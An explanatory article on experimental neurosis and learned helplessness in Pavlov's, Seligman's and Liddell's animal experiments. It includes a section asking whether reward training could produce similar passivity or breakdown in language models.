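# Experimental neurosis and learned helplessness: emotional disorders produced by training, in animals and perhaps in AI systems

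## What are experimental neurosis and learned helplessness?

Experimental neurosis and learned helplessness are two disturbances of behaviour that experimenters have produced in animals by training, rather than by surgery or drugs. In the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov's laboratory, around 1921, a dog learned that a circle of light on a screen meant food and that an ellipse meant none. When the experimenter made the ellipse almost round, the dog, quiet until then, began to squeal, wriggle and bite through the equipment. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, described its state as an acute neurosis. In the learned helplessness experiment, at the University of Pennsylvania, two graduate students gave dogs electric shocks that the dogs could not stop. A day later they put the dogs in a box where jumping over a barrier ended the shock. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic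 Shock*, reported that six of the eight dogs failed to escape on at least nine trials out of ten, compared with one of eight untreated dogs.

An experimental neurosis is a lasting disturbance of behaviour that a training procedure produces in an animal, for example by requiring a discrimination the animal cannot make. Researchers never quite agreed on what counted. According to the psychologist Robert Boakes (2023), in *Ivan Pavlov, Conditioned Reflexes and Experimental Neuroses*, the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe required anxiety, persistence and a response that did the animal no good. Jules Masserman, another psychiatrist, used looser criteria that included both a quiet cat that grew restless and a lively cat that grew passive.

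Learned helplessness is the failure to escape, or to solve a task that the subject could master, after earlier events that it could not control. "Control" has an exact meaning here. A subject has control over an outcome if the outcome's probability differs according to whether the subject responds:

P(outcome | response) ≠ P(outcome | no response)

If a shock stops within five seconds 90% of the time when a dog presses a panel, and 10% of the time when the dog doesn't, the dog has control over the shock. If the shock stops 30% of the time either way, the dog has no control, even though the shock will sometimes happen to stop just after a press. Psychologists call the difference between the two probabilities a contingency.

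The name "learned helplessness" is awkward because it implies a theory of the cause. Seligman and Maier first argued that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. Half a century later, in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote that this theory "got it backwards" and that the passivity is not learned. The older theory survives in current definitions, such as the one in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, a 2025 review, which describes an animal that learns its efforts are in vain. It is safest to use the term only for the observable failure and to leave its cause open.

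### The training procedures

Pavlovian conditioning is learning that one event signals another. A dog salivates without training when meat reaches its mouth. Pavlov called the meat the unconditioned stimulus and the salivation the unconditioned response. If a metronome ticks just before the meat arrives enough times, the dog comes to salivate at the ticking alone, and the metronome is then a conditioned stimulus. Pavlov got his best results when the signal started before the food and overlapped with it, and poor results when both started together.

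Extinction is the decline of the trained response when the signal keeps coming without the food or acid that used to follow it. One of Pavlov's students, Snarskii, squirted acid from a bottle into a dog's mouth until the sight of the bottle made the dog salivate. He then kept showing the bottle without using it, and the dog salivated less and less. After a few days' rest, a dog in such an experiment will often salivate to the signal again, and Pavlov concluded that extinction was a kind of inhibition, which held back a response the animal still had.

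Discrimination is responding to one stimulus and not to a similar one. Without training in discrimination, a dog that has learned to salivate to one tone also salivates to neighbouring tones, but less as they get further from the original. This is called generalisation. To train discrimination, an experimenter feeds the dog after one stimulus and never after the other. Pavlov's laboratory used this method to measure the senses, starting with two metronome rates that were far apart and bringing them closer session by session until the dog treated them alike. The experiment with the circle and the ellipse began as a test of this kind and was not designed to upset the dog.

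In all these procedures the dog's behaviour does not affect the outcome. The food, for example, comes whether or not the dog salivates. In instrumental training, the outcome depends on what the animal does. Jerzy Konorski and Stefan Miller, two medical students in Warsaw in the 1920s, stood a dog named Bobek in front of a lamp, switched it on, lifted his forepaw by hand and fed him. After several rounds Bobek lifted the paw himself whenever the lamp came on. Konorski and Miller wrote to Pavlov that his theory could not explain this. Pavlov at first rejected the idea of a second kind of learning, but he had his staff repeat the experiment and eventually accepted the idea.

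Escape and avoidance training are forms of instrumental training that use something unpleasant. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000), in *From Helplessness to Hope*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a warning signal comes on and a shock follows some seconds later. An animal can escape the shock by responding during it, or avoid it by responding during the warning. The standard apparatus for dogs was the shuttle box, which has a metal grid floor and a barrier between its two compartments. In Seligman and Maier's version, the barrier was as high as the dog's shoulder. The lights dimmed, and the dog had ten seconds to jump the barrier. If it didn't, current ran through the grid until the dog jumped or a minute had passed since the lights dimmed. A session had ten such trials, about a minute and a half apart.

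The shocks given before the shuttle box test belong to the Pavlovian side of this division. Overmier and Seligman (1967) strapped dogs into a hammock, gave one group 64 five-second shocks about a minute and a half apart, and tested the dogs in the shuttle box roughly a day later. This was Pavlovian conditioning without the signal, and the animal had no control over what happened to it, as is always the case in such conditioning. Experimenters had used Pavlovian conditioning for decades without treating this lack of control as part of the animal's experience.

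### How the results differed from ordinary learning

The effects that spread beyond the training task in these experiments were ones nobody had trained. Spread alone would not be remarkable, since trained responses normally generalise. Pavlov's dog could not tell a circle from an ellipse with axes in the ratio 9:8, which is a reasonable limit for a dog. But it also lost the easy 2:1 discrimination it had mastered long before, and it began barking violently when anyone brought it into the room. After Wolpe's cats received shocks in a cage, they refused meat anywhere in that cage, even after up to three days without food. They also showed signs of anxiety in other rooms, and the anxiety was stronger the more a room resembled the original one. Generalisation would predict this gradient, so some of the spread in Wolpe's experiments may have been ordinary conditioned fear. It is harder to explain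 the dog's loss of the 2:1 discrimination this way.

In later experiments, most of them on rats, inescapable shock also reduced aggression, eating, drinking and contact with other animals, disrupted sleep and made fear slower to fade (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023, *From helplessness to controllability*). The same amount of shock did not have these effects when the animal could stop it. In people, the effect carried over from one kind of task to another. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) gave some volunteers unsolvable discrimination problems and others an unpleasant tone that they could not turn off. Both experiences led to failures on two later tests, escaping in a shuttle box and solving anagrams.

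Experimental neurosis and learned helplessness differ in how long they outlast the training that produced them. In 1927 Howard Liddell, a physiologist at Cornell University, disturbed a sheep by increasing the number of signalled shocks in each session. The sheep stayed agitated in later sessions with no signals and no shocks, and Boakes describes the result as a chronic emotional disorder. Helplessness after a single session of shock was much briefer. Overmier and Seligman found none when they waited 48 hours before the test, and Baratta and colleagues give two to three days as the usual duration. However, five of the six dogs that failed in Seligman and Maier's experiment failed on every trial again a week later, though they had already been through one bad session in the shuttle box itself, which might have refreshed the effect. Better evidence that helplessness can last comes from Seligman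 and Groves's *Nontransient learned helplessness* (1970), in which dogs received several spaced sessions of inescapable shock before any test and failures still occurred a week later. Lasting helplessness therefore seems to need repetition, and the claim that helplessness outlives its cause is weaker than the same claim about experimental neurosis.

Both conditions also harmed the animal. A dog that never jumped in the shuttle box received fifty seconds of shock on every trial, or about 33 minutes over the forty trials of a longer experiment. Some dogs jumped once or twice, ended the shock, and then went back to sitting through it, whereas an untreated dog that had jumped successfully once reliably did so again. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, called the behaviour maladaptive. The word fits the shuttle box better than the hammock, where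 no response helped and a dog lost nothing when it stopped struggling. The harm came when the dog remained passive in the shuttle box, where one jump would have ended the shock.

### From Pavlov's laboratory to 2016

Research on experimental neurosis ran from the 1910s to the 1950s, and most of the later work took place in the United States. The dates up to Wolpe come from Boakes.

- 1911: Maria Erofeeva, one of the first women to work in Pavlov's laboratory, used an electric shock as the signal for food. Some of her dogs learned to salivate to it, but others behaved abnormally for a long time afterwards.
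- About 1921: Nadezhda Shenger-Krestovnikova ran the experiment with the circle and the ellipse. Pavlov's label, "experimental neurosis", owed something to Freud's case histories, though he rejected Freud's theories.
- 1924: A flood reached the kennels in Leningrad, and staff saved the dogs by making them swim. Some of the dogs showed disturbed reflexes for a considerable time, and Pavlov spent much of his last decade on such disorders.
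- 1927: An English translation of Pavlov's lectures appeared. In the same year Liddell, in a hurry for data, doubled the number of pairings of metronome and shock from 10 to 20 a session and got his first neurotic sheep by accident.
- 1930s: Horsley Gantt, an American doctor who had spent several years with Pavlov, set up a Pavlovian laboratory in Baltimore and reproduced the breakdown with metronome rates in place of shapes.
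- 1940s: Masserman, in Chicago, gave hungry cats a blast of air or a shock as they went to take their food.
- 1947 to 1952: Wolpe, in Johannesburg, adapted Masserman's method and then cured his cats by feeding them in a series of rooms, each more like the original than the last. A treatment for human phobias, systematic desensitisation, grew out of this.
- 1965 to 1967: Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, at the University of Pennsylvania, noticed that dogs with earlier Pavlovian shock often failed to learn escape. Seligman and Maier then traced the failure to lack of control, by comparing dogs that could stop the shocks with "yoked" dogs that received the same shocks and could not.
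- 2016: Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. Passivity, they now held, is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and what an animal learns is that it has control.

The Pennsylvania work grew out of Leaf and Overmier's tests of a theory of avoidance, not out of the research on neurosis. The dogs' failure to learn was at first a nuisance, which they got around by changing the order of the experiment. Seligman and Maier's 1967 paper cites Pavlov's book only for a remark about how long it takes to establish an inhibitory signal, and does not mention his dogs that broke down.

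### Training a language model

People now use rewards to train language models as well as animals. A language model, such as GPT-5, which underlies the chatbot ChatGPT, is a program that produces text. It consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers arrive at these weights, which nobody sets by hand.

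In pre-training, the first stage, the model goes through a very large body of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. This takes weeks or months and gives the model its broad knowledge of language and the world. Developers then train it further on chosen examples of the output they want. After that, or alongside it, they use reward training, technically called reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, something scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

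Reward training resembles instrumental training in that the consequences depend on what the system does. Developers also speak of "rewarding" and "penalising" a model, which suggests a comparison with food and shock. The procedure does not guarantee that this comparison holds, because a reward here is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters.

A model's behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, the text it is reading at the moment. The context includes the model's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and its own earlier output. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed. If a model fails at a problem twenty times in one conversation, those failures stay in the context and may affect the twenty-first attempt, but a new conversation starts without them. Training changes the weights, and the change carries over to every later conversation. A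 dog has no such division, or at least no experimenter can erase its memory of one session and keep the rest of its training intact.

Many current systems are also agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as a system that, with little or no human oversight, makes plans to achieve goals, adapts over many uncertain steps and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites. Agents matter for the comparison because they can fail many times in a row during a single task. Some also have a memory tool, which can bring notes on old failures into a new context even though the weights have not changed.

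In *The experimental results obtained with animals in their application to man*, Pavlov asked for "great reserve" in applying findings about animals' hearts and stomachs to people, and for even more caution with findings about the nervous activity of dogs. A language model is much further from a dog than a person is, so the question about AI has to begin with behaviour. Can reward training leave a model passive on tasks it is able to do, or can conflict and repeated failure bring on a breakdown that spreads beyond the task? If either happens, it matters whether the change is in the weights or only in the context, and whether its cause has anything in common with what happened to the dogs.

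## How did Pavlov's dogs break down?

Dogs in Pavlov's laboratory broke down after having to tell apart stimuli that were too similar, after painful shocks that signalled food, after long or abrupt demands to hold back a response, and after a flood. Pavlov attributed nearly all these cases to a collision between two processes in the cortex, which he called excitation and inhibition. His experiments give good evidence that some dogs broke down, but much weaker evidence for his explanation.

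### The circle and the ellipse

Shenger-Krestovnikova at first showed the dog only the circle and fed it each time. Once the dog salivated reliably at the circle, Shenger-Krestovnikova began to show it an ellipse without food. The first ellipse was twice as long as it was wide (2:1) and matched the circle in area and brightness, so the two differed only in shape. The dog soon learned to tell them apart.

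She moved on to rounder ellipses, with ratios of 3:2, 4:3 and so on, and never gave food after any of them. By Pavlov's account the dog learned quickly at first and then more slowly, until she reached 9:8, an ellipse only an eighth longer than it is wide. At first the dog produced a single drop of saliva for that ellipse and seemed able to tell it from the circle, though not perfectly. Over three more weeks of training, the discrimination got worse and then vanished, and the dog salivated as much for the ellipse as for the circle. At the same time the dog, which had been quiet, began to squeal and struggle, and Pavlov called it neurotic. It also failed to tell the 2:1 ellipse from the circle.

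Shenger-Krestovnikova then retrained the dog, starting again from 2:1. It learned that easy discrimination half as fast as it had the first time, but it grew calmer as it learned and eventually behaved normally. It relearned the finer discriminations faster than it had first learned them. When she first showed it the 9:8 ellipse again, the dog produced no saliva. From the second showing onwards it could not discriminate, and it became as agitated as before. She did no more experiments with it.

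The second collapse is the most valuable part of the experiment. Illness or something that happened in the kennels could explain a single breakdown in one dog. But this dog recovered on easy ellipses and broke down again on the same hard one, which makes a coincidence much less likely.

Fine discriminations were not harmful in themselves. Other dogs in the laboratory could tell a metronome at 100 beats a minute from one at 96, or two tones an eighth of a tone apart, and Pavlov mentions no disturbance in them. But the dog trained with the 9:8 ellipse could not keep the discrimination up. Pavlov thought it could still detect the difference but could not go on acting on it. In an earlier lecture, however, he wondered whether the perfect first trial after retraining was a real discrimination. He knew that an unfamiliar sight could suppress a dog's responses, so a dry mouth on one trial is weak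 evidence that the dog saw the difference. If it never did, it could not predict which round shapes would bring food, which is a different difficulty from a conflict between two signals.

### A shock that meant food

Erofeeva had seen a similar collapse ten years earlier. She applied a weak electric current to a dog's skin before feeding the dog, and gradually made the current stronger. Eventually the dog responded to a severe shock by turning towards its food, licking its lips and salivating, without the struggling that such a shock normally causes. The response stayed stable for many months. Burning or injuring the skin instead of shocking it had the same effect.

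The experimenters then moved the shock to new places on the skin. The dog kept responding as if to food at several of them, but when the experimenters added one more, it fought violently. It now fought even a very weak current that had drawn no reaction before the training, including at the original place. A second dog broke down at the ninth new place. A third got as far as the thirteenth, and broke down only when the experimenters shocked several of the places on the same day.

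All three dogs became more restless and excited than they had ever been. One could start relearning after three months, with much more difficulty than the first time. The other two, probably the two that Boakes counts as showing prolonged disturbance, did not recover even after a longer break. All three had first learned to salivate to the shock, so the breakdown did not come from a failure to learn.

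The food's role is unclear, because repeated severe shocks alone might make any dog violently sensitive to current. Pavlov describes no dog that received the same shocks in the same places without food. That comparison would have separated the effect of a conflict between pain and feeding from the effect of pain alone.

### Waiting, switching and reversing

After these accidents the laboratory began to produce disturbances on purpose. Maria Petrova, one of Pavlov's closest collaborators, worked with two dogs he had picked for their opposite temperaments, one excitable and one inclined to inhibition. Each dog had six signals for food, and at first the food came five seconds after a signal started. Petrova lengthened the wait by five seconds a day until it reached three minutes, which takes about five weeks. The dogs had to learn to hold back their saliva for most of each signal.

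The inhibited dog managed this without trouble. The excitable dog became agitated when the wait reached two minutes, and at three minutes it thrashed, howled and salivated constantly. Petrova stopped and used only one signal until the dog was calm. She then brought back all six signals with a five-second wait and lengthened the wait day by day as before. This time the dog reached three minutes with no disturbance, and slept through the first part of each wait. The task was therefore within the dog's ability, and whether it broke down depended on the order of training.

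Switching quickly between signals could also cause a breakdown. One dog had learned that touches on the skin at 24 a minute meant food and touches at 12 a minute meant none. In one session the experimenter switched from the slow rate to the fast one without the usual pause. Pavlov reports that every trained response to a food signal disappeared for several days, and that the dog took 36 days to return to normal. A single switch upset some dogs, others broke down only after many repetitions, and some, Pavlov admits, showed no effect after a great many switches over many days.

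A third method was to reverse what a signal meant. Dr Rickman, another of Pavlov's collaborators, had a timid dog that salivated to a metronome at 120 beats a minute but not at 60. After the slow rate had occurred 266 times without food, Rickman started feeding the dog after it. The first trace of saliva came at the 17th feeding and a good amount at the 27th, but by the 30th it had fallen to nothing. From then on the metronome, at either rate, disrupted the dog's responses to whatever signals followed it in the same session. Sessions without the metronome went normally at first. After an eleven-day break from the metronome, Rickman tried the fast rate once more, and from the next day any strong signal shut down the dog's responses.

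Rickman's dog looked healthy throughout and ate eagerly when it was loose on the floor. Pavlov still classed its state as pathological, based only on measurements of its saliva. His "neuroses" thus ranged from abnormal salivation in a dog that seemed healthy to howling in a dog that nobody could work with.

### The flood

When the storm of 23 September 1924 flooded the kennels, the dogs swam in groups to the main laboratory, a quarter of a mile away, amid breaking waves and the noise of falling trees. Staff then crowded them together on the first floor. The dogs did not fight, although they usually did when put together. Only the dogs Pavlov called inhibitable were disturbed afterwards, some for months.

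One dog, from Dr Speransky's experiments, was strong and had ten very regular trained responses, six to signals for food and four to signals for no food. A week after the flood it was restless in the experimental room, barely responded to any signal, and turned its head away from food, even after three days without eating. Pavlov then had the experimenter sit in the room, where dogs normally worked alone. The responses came back in the first session, and the dog ate eagerly. When the experimenter left, the disturbance returned.

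The laboratory slowly brought the dog back to normal by having the experimenter alternately stay and leave. But a single use of the buzzer, which had been the dog's strongest signal for food before the flood, eliminated nearly all its other responses, and the dog stared at the door. Recovery took 47 days of such sessions. The experimenters then let a little water trickle silently under the door and form a pool near the dog's table. Pavlov concluded that even this small reminder was enough to bring the disturbance back. Months later, daily use of the buzzer again weakened the dog's responses. Hiding the experimenter's clothes in the room, where the dog could only smell them, was enough to restore the responses.

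A second dog still took food after the flood, but it salivated most to the signal that meant no food. For a long time afterwards, using that signal once could weaken or abolish all the dog's responses for days. The experimenters finally worked with the dog free on the floor instead of in its stand, and according to Pavlov it returned to ordinary experiments eight months after the flood. A third dog, a very timid bitch the staff called "Brains", became so fragile that she fell asleep over her plate. Pavlov wrote that he could not tell whether the flood, age, pregnancy or an inborn weakness was responsible.

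A theory of conflict does not easily explain the breakdowns after the flood, because the flood did not require the dogs to hold back one response while making another. Much of what Speransky's dog did looks like fear. Water revived the reaction much as a trained signal would, and company relieved it. The buzzer's effect is harder to explain as a reminder, because the buzzer had always signaled food and had played no part in the flood.

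### The collision theory and the dogs' temperaments

Pavlov believed that a signal for food sets off excitation at a point in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that a signal that never brings food sets off inhibition, which he thought also caused extinction. In his theory, each process spreads over the cortex and then shrinks back to where it began, and the two are in balance in a dog that discriminates well.

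Pavlov explained most of the breakdowns as conflicts between excitation and inhibition. As the ellipse grew rounder, the dog had to excite and inhibit the same response to almost identical shapes, until one process overwhelmed the other. Erofeeva's dogs had to inhibit an inborn defence against pain while the same shock excited their response to food. When the fast touches followed the slow ones without a pause, excitation began before the inhibition had died away.

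Pavlov thought a dog's temperament determined which process gave way, excitation or inhibition. In 1927 he classified his dogs by the four temperaments of ancient medicine, with the sanguine and melancholic at the extremes and the choleric and phlegmatic in between. His sanguine dogs were lively and over-friendly, sniffed at everything, and fell asleep as soon as the experiment became monotonous. His melancholic dogs slunk along the walls and cowered at a raised voice, but once they were used to the room their responses were remarkably exact. One melancholic dog, "Brains", still treated the staff as enemies after five years, although they had always handled her gently. Broadly, Pavlov sorted his animals into those that leaned towards excitation and those that leaned towards inhibition.

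Petrova's two dogs provided the most direct test. After the experiment with long waits, she began training both in late March to salivate to an electric shock. Both broke down, though this time she had not moved the shock to new places. The excitable dog began salivating early during the long waits, and a hissing sound that used to cancel a food signal became a food signal itself. The quiet dog lost nearly all its responses to food signals, lost weight, and became dull. Petrova stopped work and gave it extra food and cod-liver oil, which restored its weight and alertness but not its responses.

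Pavlov had judged the dogs' temperaments from their general behaviour before they broke down, so he did not choose the labels to fit the outcomes. But he had only one dog of each temperament, and any two dogs may react differently to the same strain. He compared the two outcomes with human neurasthenia, in which he thought inhibition was too weak, and hysteria, in which he thought it was too strong. He based this comparison on what he called casual observation.

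Pavlov's account of the types also changed. In 1927 he had considered the timid dogs especially good at inhibition. *Использование экспериментальных данных, полученных на животных, для понимания патофизиологических механизмов нервных расстройств* (Громова, 2020), a Russian history of Pavlov's clinics, describes the scheme he held by the early 1930s. It had a balanced type, a strong type with poor inhibition, and a weak type in which both excitation and inhibition were feeble, especially inhibition.

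### Treatments

Rest was the simplest treatment. Some dogs recovered with rest alone, but two of Erofeeva's did not, and neither of Petrova's improved during a break from experiments. Easier work sometimes helped when rest had not. Another of Petrova's dogs panted heavily and salivated to every signal, including those that had meant no food. Petrova dropped the no-food signals, but this made no difference. She then left out sounds and used only lights and touches, which Pavlov considered weak stimuli, and the dog calmed down at once. Some days later it began to distinguish touches at two places on its skin again without retraining, and she could gradually bring back the stronger signals.

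The best-known treatment was bromide, a common sedative of the period. Petrova's excitable dog had been disturbed for several months when she began giving it two grams of potassium bromide a day, dissolved in water, as an enema. The dog regained its ability to hold back responses in order, starting with the distinction between touches and ending with the long waits. By the tenth day all its responses were normal. She stopped the drug after eleven days, and the dog stayed well for the remaining two and a half months of the work.

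Bromide did not help the quiet dog. Pavlov took the contrast as support for his theory, arguing that bromide strengthens inhibition and so helps only a dog that has lost it. He said the drug was not just damping the brain down, because the excitable dog salivated to food signals as much as before. That dog's recovery over ten days, after months without change, does suggest that the drug did something. But the staff then left the quiet dog alone for a very long time and were surprised to find that it had recovered without treatment. Petrova had no untreated excitable dog to show how long recovery would have taken without bromide.

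Pavlov applied the idea to medicine. In 1931 his institute opened a psychiatric clinic and a clinic for neuroses, each with 25 beds, where doctors tried prolonged sleep as a treatment because they thought inhibition protects the cells of the cortex. According to Громова, the institute's director told a government commission in 1933 that the attempt had succeeded, but this was the institute's own judgment and not the result of a trial.

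### How much the dogs could prove

The laboratory measured saliva, usually as drops in the first half minute or so of a signal, and described the dog's behavior in words. Pavlov inferred everything about excitation and inhibition in the cortex from these two kinds of record. This caused a serious problem when different dogs did the same thing. Petrova's excitable dog salivated to signals that meant no food, and Pavlov concluded that its inhibition had weakened. When her quiet dog later did the same, he concluded that its inhibition was intact and that excitation had entered an abnormal phase, in which signals work in reverse. He may have been right about both dogs, and the quiet dog's earlier loss of responses gave him some reason to treat it differently. But he had no separate measure of either process, so he could take salivation to the wrong signal as evidence of weak inhibition or of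 disturbed excitation, depending on the dog's type.

The theory could also accommodate behaviour that seemed to contradict a dog's type. One very submissive dog stood motionless in its stand for hours, then howled and flung itself about as soon as someone released it. Pavlov suggested that long inhibition had produced a rebound of excitation. If this explanation is allowed, agitation in a timid dog doesn't count against the theory, and it is difficult to say what behaviour would.

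Pavlov's picture of the cortex was also out of date. Boakes points out that he still imagined nerve cells as a continuous net along which waves could travel, decades after other physiologists had accepted that they are separate cells. Konorski, who had worked in Pavlov's laboratory, later proposed that two similar signals excite overlapping sets of cells, which would explain why a dog confuses them without any travelling waves. A dog could still be torn between two responses if there were no such waves, so this objection counts against Pavlov's physiology more than against the general idea of conflict.

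These experiments used very few dogs, with one in the circle experiment, three in Erofeeva's work and two in Petrova's comparison. The cases also overlapped, because Rickman's metronome dog was the second of the flood dogs described above. It had been unable to cope with a metronome for much of the year after the flood, and Rickman began his experiment about fifteen months after the flood. Pavlov mentions the overlap but still attributes the metronome breakdown to conflict. It could equally have been a relapse in a dog that had never fully recovered.

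Small numbers mattered less in Pavlov's other research. Most of his findings on ordinary conditioning came from one or two dogs at a time, and Boakes notes that other researchers have since repeated almost all of them. One or two dogs can represent the rest when most respond alike, but only some dogs broke down, so readers need to know how many went through each procedure and stayed well. Pavlov says that some did but doesn't give a count. He also says in his bibliography that many of the experiments in the lectures were still unpublished or in progress, though Shenger-Krestovnikova had published hers in 1921.

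Pavlov could compare each dog with its own past, because the laboratory knew its normal responses in detail, often from years of work, and had records of one flood dog from the day before the storm. This is a reasonable way to show that a dog has changed, but it can't show which part of the procedure changed it. Shenger-Krestovnikova's dog spent weeks in a harness, met many trials without food, and faced a discrimination it could not sustain. To show that conflict did the harm, the laboratory would have needed a second dog with the same sessions and number of feedings but only easy ellipses, and a third that got food at random after a single shape, so that its trials were unpredictable without two competing signals. Pavlov describes no such dogs, and when Wolpe later shocked cats without any conflict over food, they developed many of the same symptoms.

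## Was conflict the cause of the breakdowns?

Conflict probably caused fewer of the breakdowns than Pavlov thought. Between the late 1920s and the 1950s, four laboratories in the United States and one in South Africa used training to disturb sheep, goats, pigs, dogs, cats and rats. Most of the experimenters arranged a conflict, such as food and pain in the same place. But Wolpe got much the same result in cats with shock alone, and Liddell came to believe that the conflicts he had arranged for his sheep were unnecessary. Conflict is a better explanation for the animals that broke down without any shock, because their breakdowns are hard to explain by fear.

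### Liddell's sheep and pigs

Liddell's work on neurosis grew out of a study of the thyroid gland. He removed the gland from young sheep to find out whether this dulled their minds, as thyroid deficiency does in people. Sheep often bear twins, so he could operate on one twin and compare it with the other. Three years of maze tests gave no clear answer, partly because the sheep stopped to eat weeds or lie down. In 1923 he heard a lecture by a former assistant of Pavlov and took up conditioning instead. He could not use saliva as a measure because sheep chew the cud and salivate all the time. He strapped each sheep into a harness on a platform, gave its foreleg a mild shock after a series of metronome clicks, and recorded whether it learned to lift the leg. Boakes quotes his remark that the experimenters could scarcely feel the shock on a moistened fingertip.

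*Working across species down on the farm* (Kirk and Ramsden, 2018) gives a fuller account of the accident of 1927. Liddell was training both twins to lift a leg at the sixth click of the metronome, when the shock came, but they kept lifting it at the fourth or fifth. After he doubled the day's work, the normal twin struggled violently at the sound of the metronome, made small jerks with the trained leg, and eventually refused to enter the laboratory. The twin without a thyroid walked in willingly and learned to wait, even when Liddell doubled its work a second time. He concluded that removing the thyroid had dulled the animal's emotions without affecting its intelligence.

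Pavlov could have used his theory to explain the normal twin's breakdown, since waiting for the sixth click means holding back a response, as Petrova's dog had to do during its long waits. But both sheep had been struggling with the wait for several days before the breakdown, and then the amount of work changed. The calm twin faced the same demands, so the schedule did not cause a breakdown in every sheep. This is only one pair, though, and sheep without a thyroid are often weak and lethargic, so the operated twin may have been just as disturbed but had less energy to show it.

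Liddell then set out to produce breakdowns, using hard discriminations like those of Pavlov and Gantt. He made two signals more and more alike, with food after one and nothing or a mild shock after the other, or he swapped their meanings. The animals fought the harness, breathed irregularly and lost the ability to tell the signals apart. Curtis (1938) describes a sheep whose trained response had disappeared during work of this kind. When the experimenters gave it only the positive signal for a few weeks, the response came back in an exaggerated form and spread to all the negative signals, including those the sheep had once told apart most easily. The dog trained with the circle had similarly lost its easy discrimination. Curtis suspected two possible causes: the discriminations were delicate, and the daily tests may have been too long and included too many of them.

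In another procedure, the experimenters gave a sheep alternating tones every seven minutes to set up a steady rhythm of acting and holding back. This kind of schedule makes it even harder to isolate the effect of conflict, because an animal that alternates between two tasks for a long session also spends a long time in the laboratory.

The pigs in *Experimental Neurosis in the Pig* (Curtis, 1937) faced more than a hard discrimination. They spent a year getting used to two settings on alternate days. In one, a continuous tone stopped for ten seconds and a piece of apple dropped into a covered box. In the other, a higher tone stopped and a shock followed. Later, according to Kirk and Ramsden, the experimenters reversed the signals, so that the tone for food brought a shock. They also shocked a pig whenever it touched the fence, or touched the food box without a signal. The pigs refused apple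 in the experimental room even when it was freely given, and attacked the box, the pen and the experimenters. Liddell's group eventually stopped using pigs because it found them too dangerous. The pigs thus experienced both conflict in Pavlov's sense, from the reversed signals, and ordinary punishment, such as the shocks for touching the fence.

### Restraint and vigilance

Over the years Liddell came to doubt that a collision of excitation and inhibition caused the breakdowns. He decided that hard discriminations were a needless complication and that any conditioning would lead to what he called "emotional disaster" if it went on long enough. A sheep in a field can run when it hears a sign of danger, but a sheep in a harness hears the metronome, knows a shock is coming and has to stay where it is, for an hour a day, sometimes for years. It learns to hold still, and Liddell thought that holding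 still did the harm, because the animal stayed tense and watchful and could not discharge its alarm.

Liddell also removed most of the physical restraint. In the later experiments the animal walked from the barnyard into a bare room, where a very light cable hanging from the ceiling delivered the shock and the experimenter watched through a one-way screen. Breakdowns still occurred, so the straps can't have been essential. He argued that the restraint had become psychological. One schedule, with a brief shock to the foreleg, produced animals that were withdrawn rather than agitated and held the trained leg rigid.

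Unlike Pavlov's theory, this one explains how such a weak shock could do so much harm. If the damage comes from hours of waiting, the strength of the shock matters less than the number of warnings. The theory also fits the 1927 accident, in which Liddell doubled the work without changing the problem. But it is too broad. Many of Pavlov's dogs stood in a harness through years of experiments without any sign of breakdown. Liddell could have answered that most of those dogs were waiting for food and had nothing to be on guard against, but that would limit the theory to repeated warnings of something unpleasant, and he had applied it to every type of Pavlovian conditioning. He also had few ways to measure vigilance apart from the tension and fast heartbeat that it was supposed to explain.

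In the new room, results became more consistent from one animal to the next. Liddell thought that much of the distress in the earlier work at Cornell had come from the tension of the experimenters, who had been delivering every signal and shock by hand while taking notes and minding the recorder. He suggested that the apparent differences in susceptibility among his sheep had really been differences in temperament "among the investigators". If he was right, the experimenters' irritability on the day also affected comparisons between hard and easy schedules at the old station.

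### In the barn and the pasture

Critics such as the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb suspected that the neuroses were only fear of the laboratory. Liddell had unusually good evidence against this, because his animals lived on a farm. Cornell bought 110 acres for the work in 1937, and by 1952 he had 45 sheep and 100 goats there, so he could watch disturbed animals among normal ones. At night an observer sat in a shed outside the barn and listened to the animals' hearts through a long-distance stethoscope. A normal sheep's heart beat slowly and regularly. A neurotic sheep's heart might beat twice as fast and irregularly, with premature beats, weeks or even months after the last test.

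The neurotic animals also behaved oddly in the pasture, startling easily and running in a different direction from the rest of the flock. A goat called Sonya would not graze with the others and stayed outside alone when they went into the barn. Liddell said each neurotic animal had its own system of worries.

The heart recordings are the best of this evidence because the sheep were in a dark barn, with no metronome to react to. They don't fully answer Hebb's objection, though. The barn was on the same farm, with the same people around, and a sheep that has learned to fear one room may also fear places near it. Sonya's isolation is harder to judge because a goat can be unsociable without any training, and we would need a record of how she behaved before the experiments. The laboratory did keep long records of individual animals, and one of its monographs, the National Research Council's *A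 Long-Term Study of the Experimental Neurosis in the Sheep and Dog* (1941), contains nine case histories. Liddell told a critic that the disturbances were clearly chronic, that somebody had to explain them, and that he could not.

The conflict theory also has to explain how long the breakdowns lasted. A conflict in Pavlov's sense happens during a signal or shortly after it. If an animal's heart still races at night months later, the conflict has had a lasting effect that Pavlov's spreading waves of excitation and inhibition do not obviously explain.

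### Lambs with and without their mothers

In the 1940s Liddell's group began to test lambs and kids with their mothers present or absent. In one version, they took one of a pair of twins from its mother immediately after birth and left the other with her. Between four hours and two weeks of age, both twins got mild shocks, one alone and the other with its mother in the room. The twin with its mother moved about the pen freely. The solitary one stayed frozen in place though nothing restrained it, and Liddell said it had made its own harness. The animals taken from their mothers often died within weeks.

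Neither twin had to choose between food and safety or tell one signal from another, so a conflict of signals can't explain the difference between them. The result resembles the behavior of Speransky's dog, which after the Leningrad flood worked normally only while the experimenter sat in the room. It also suggests that whether a shock does lasting harm depends on what else is happening around the animal.

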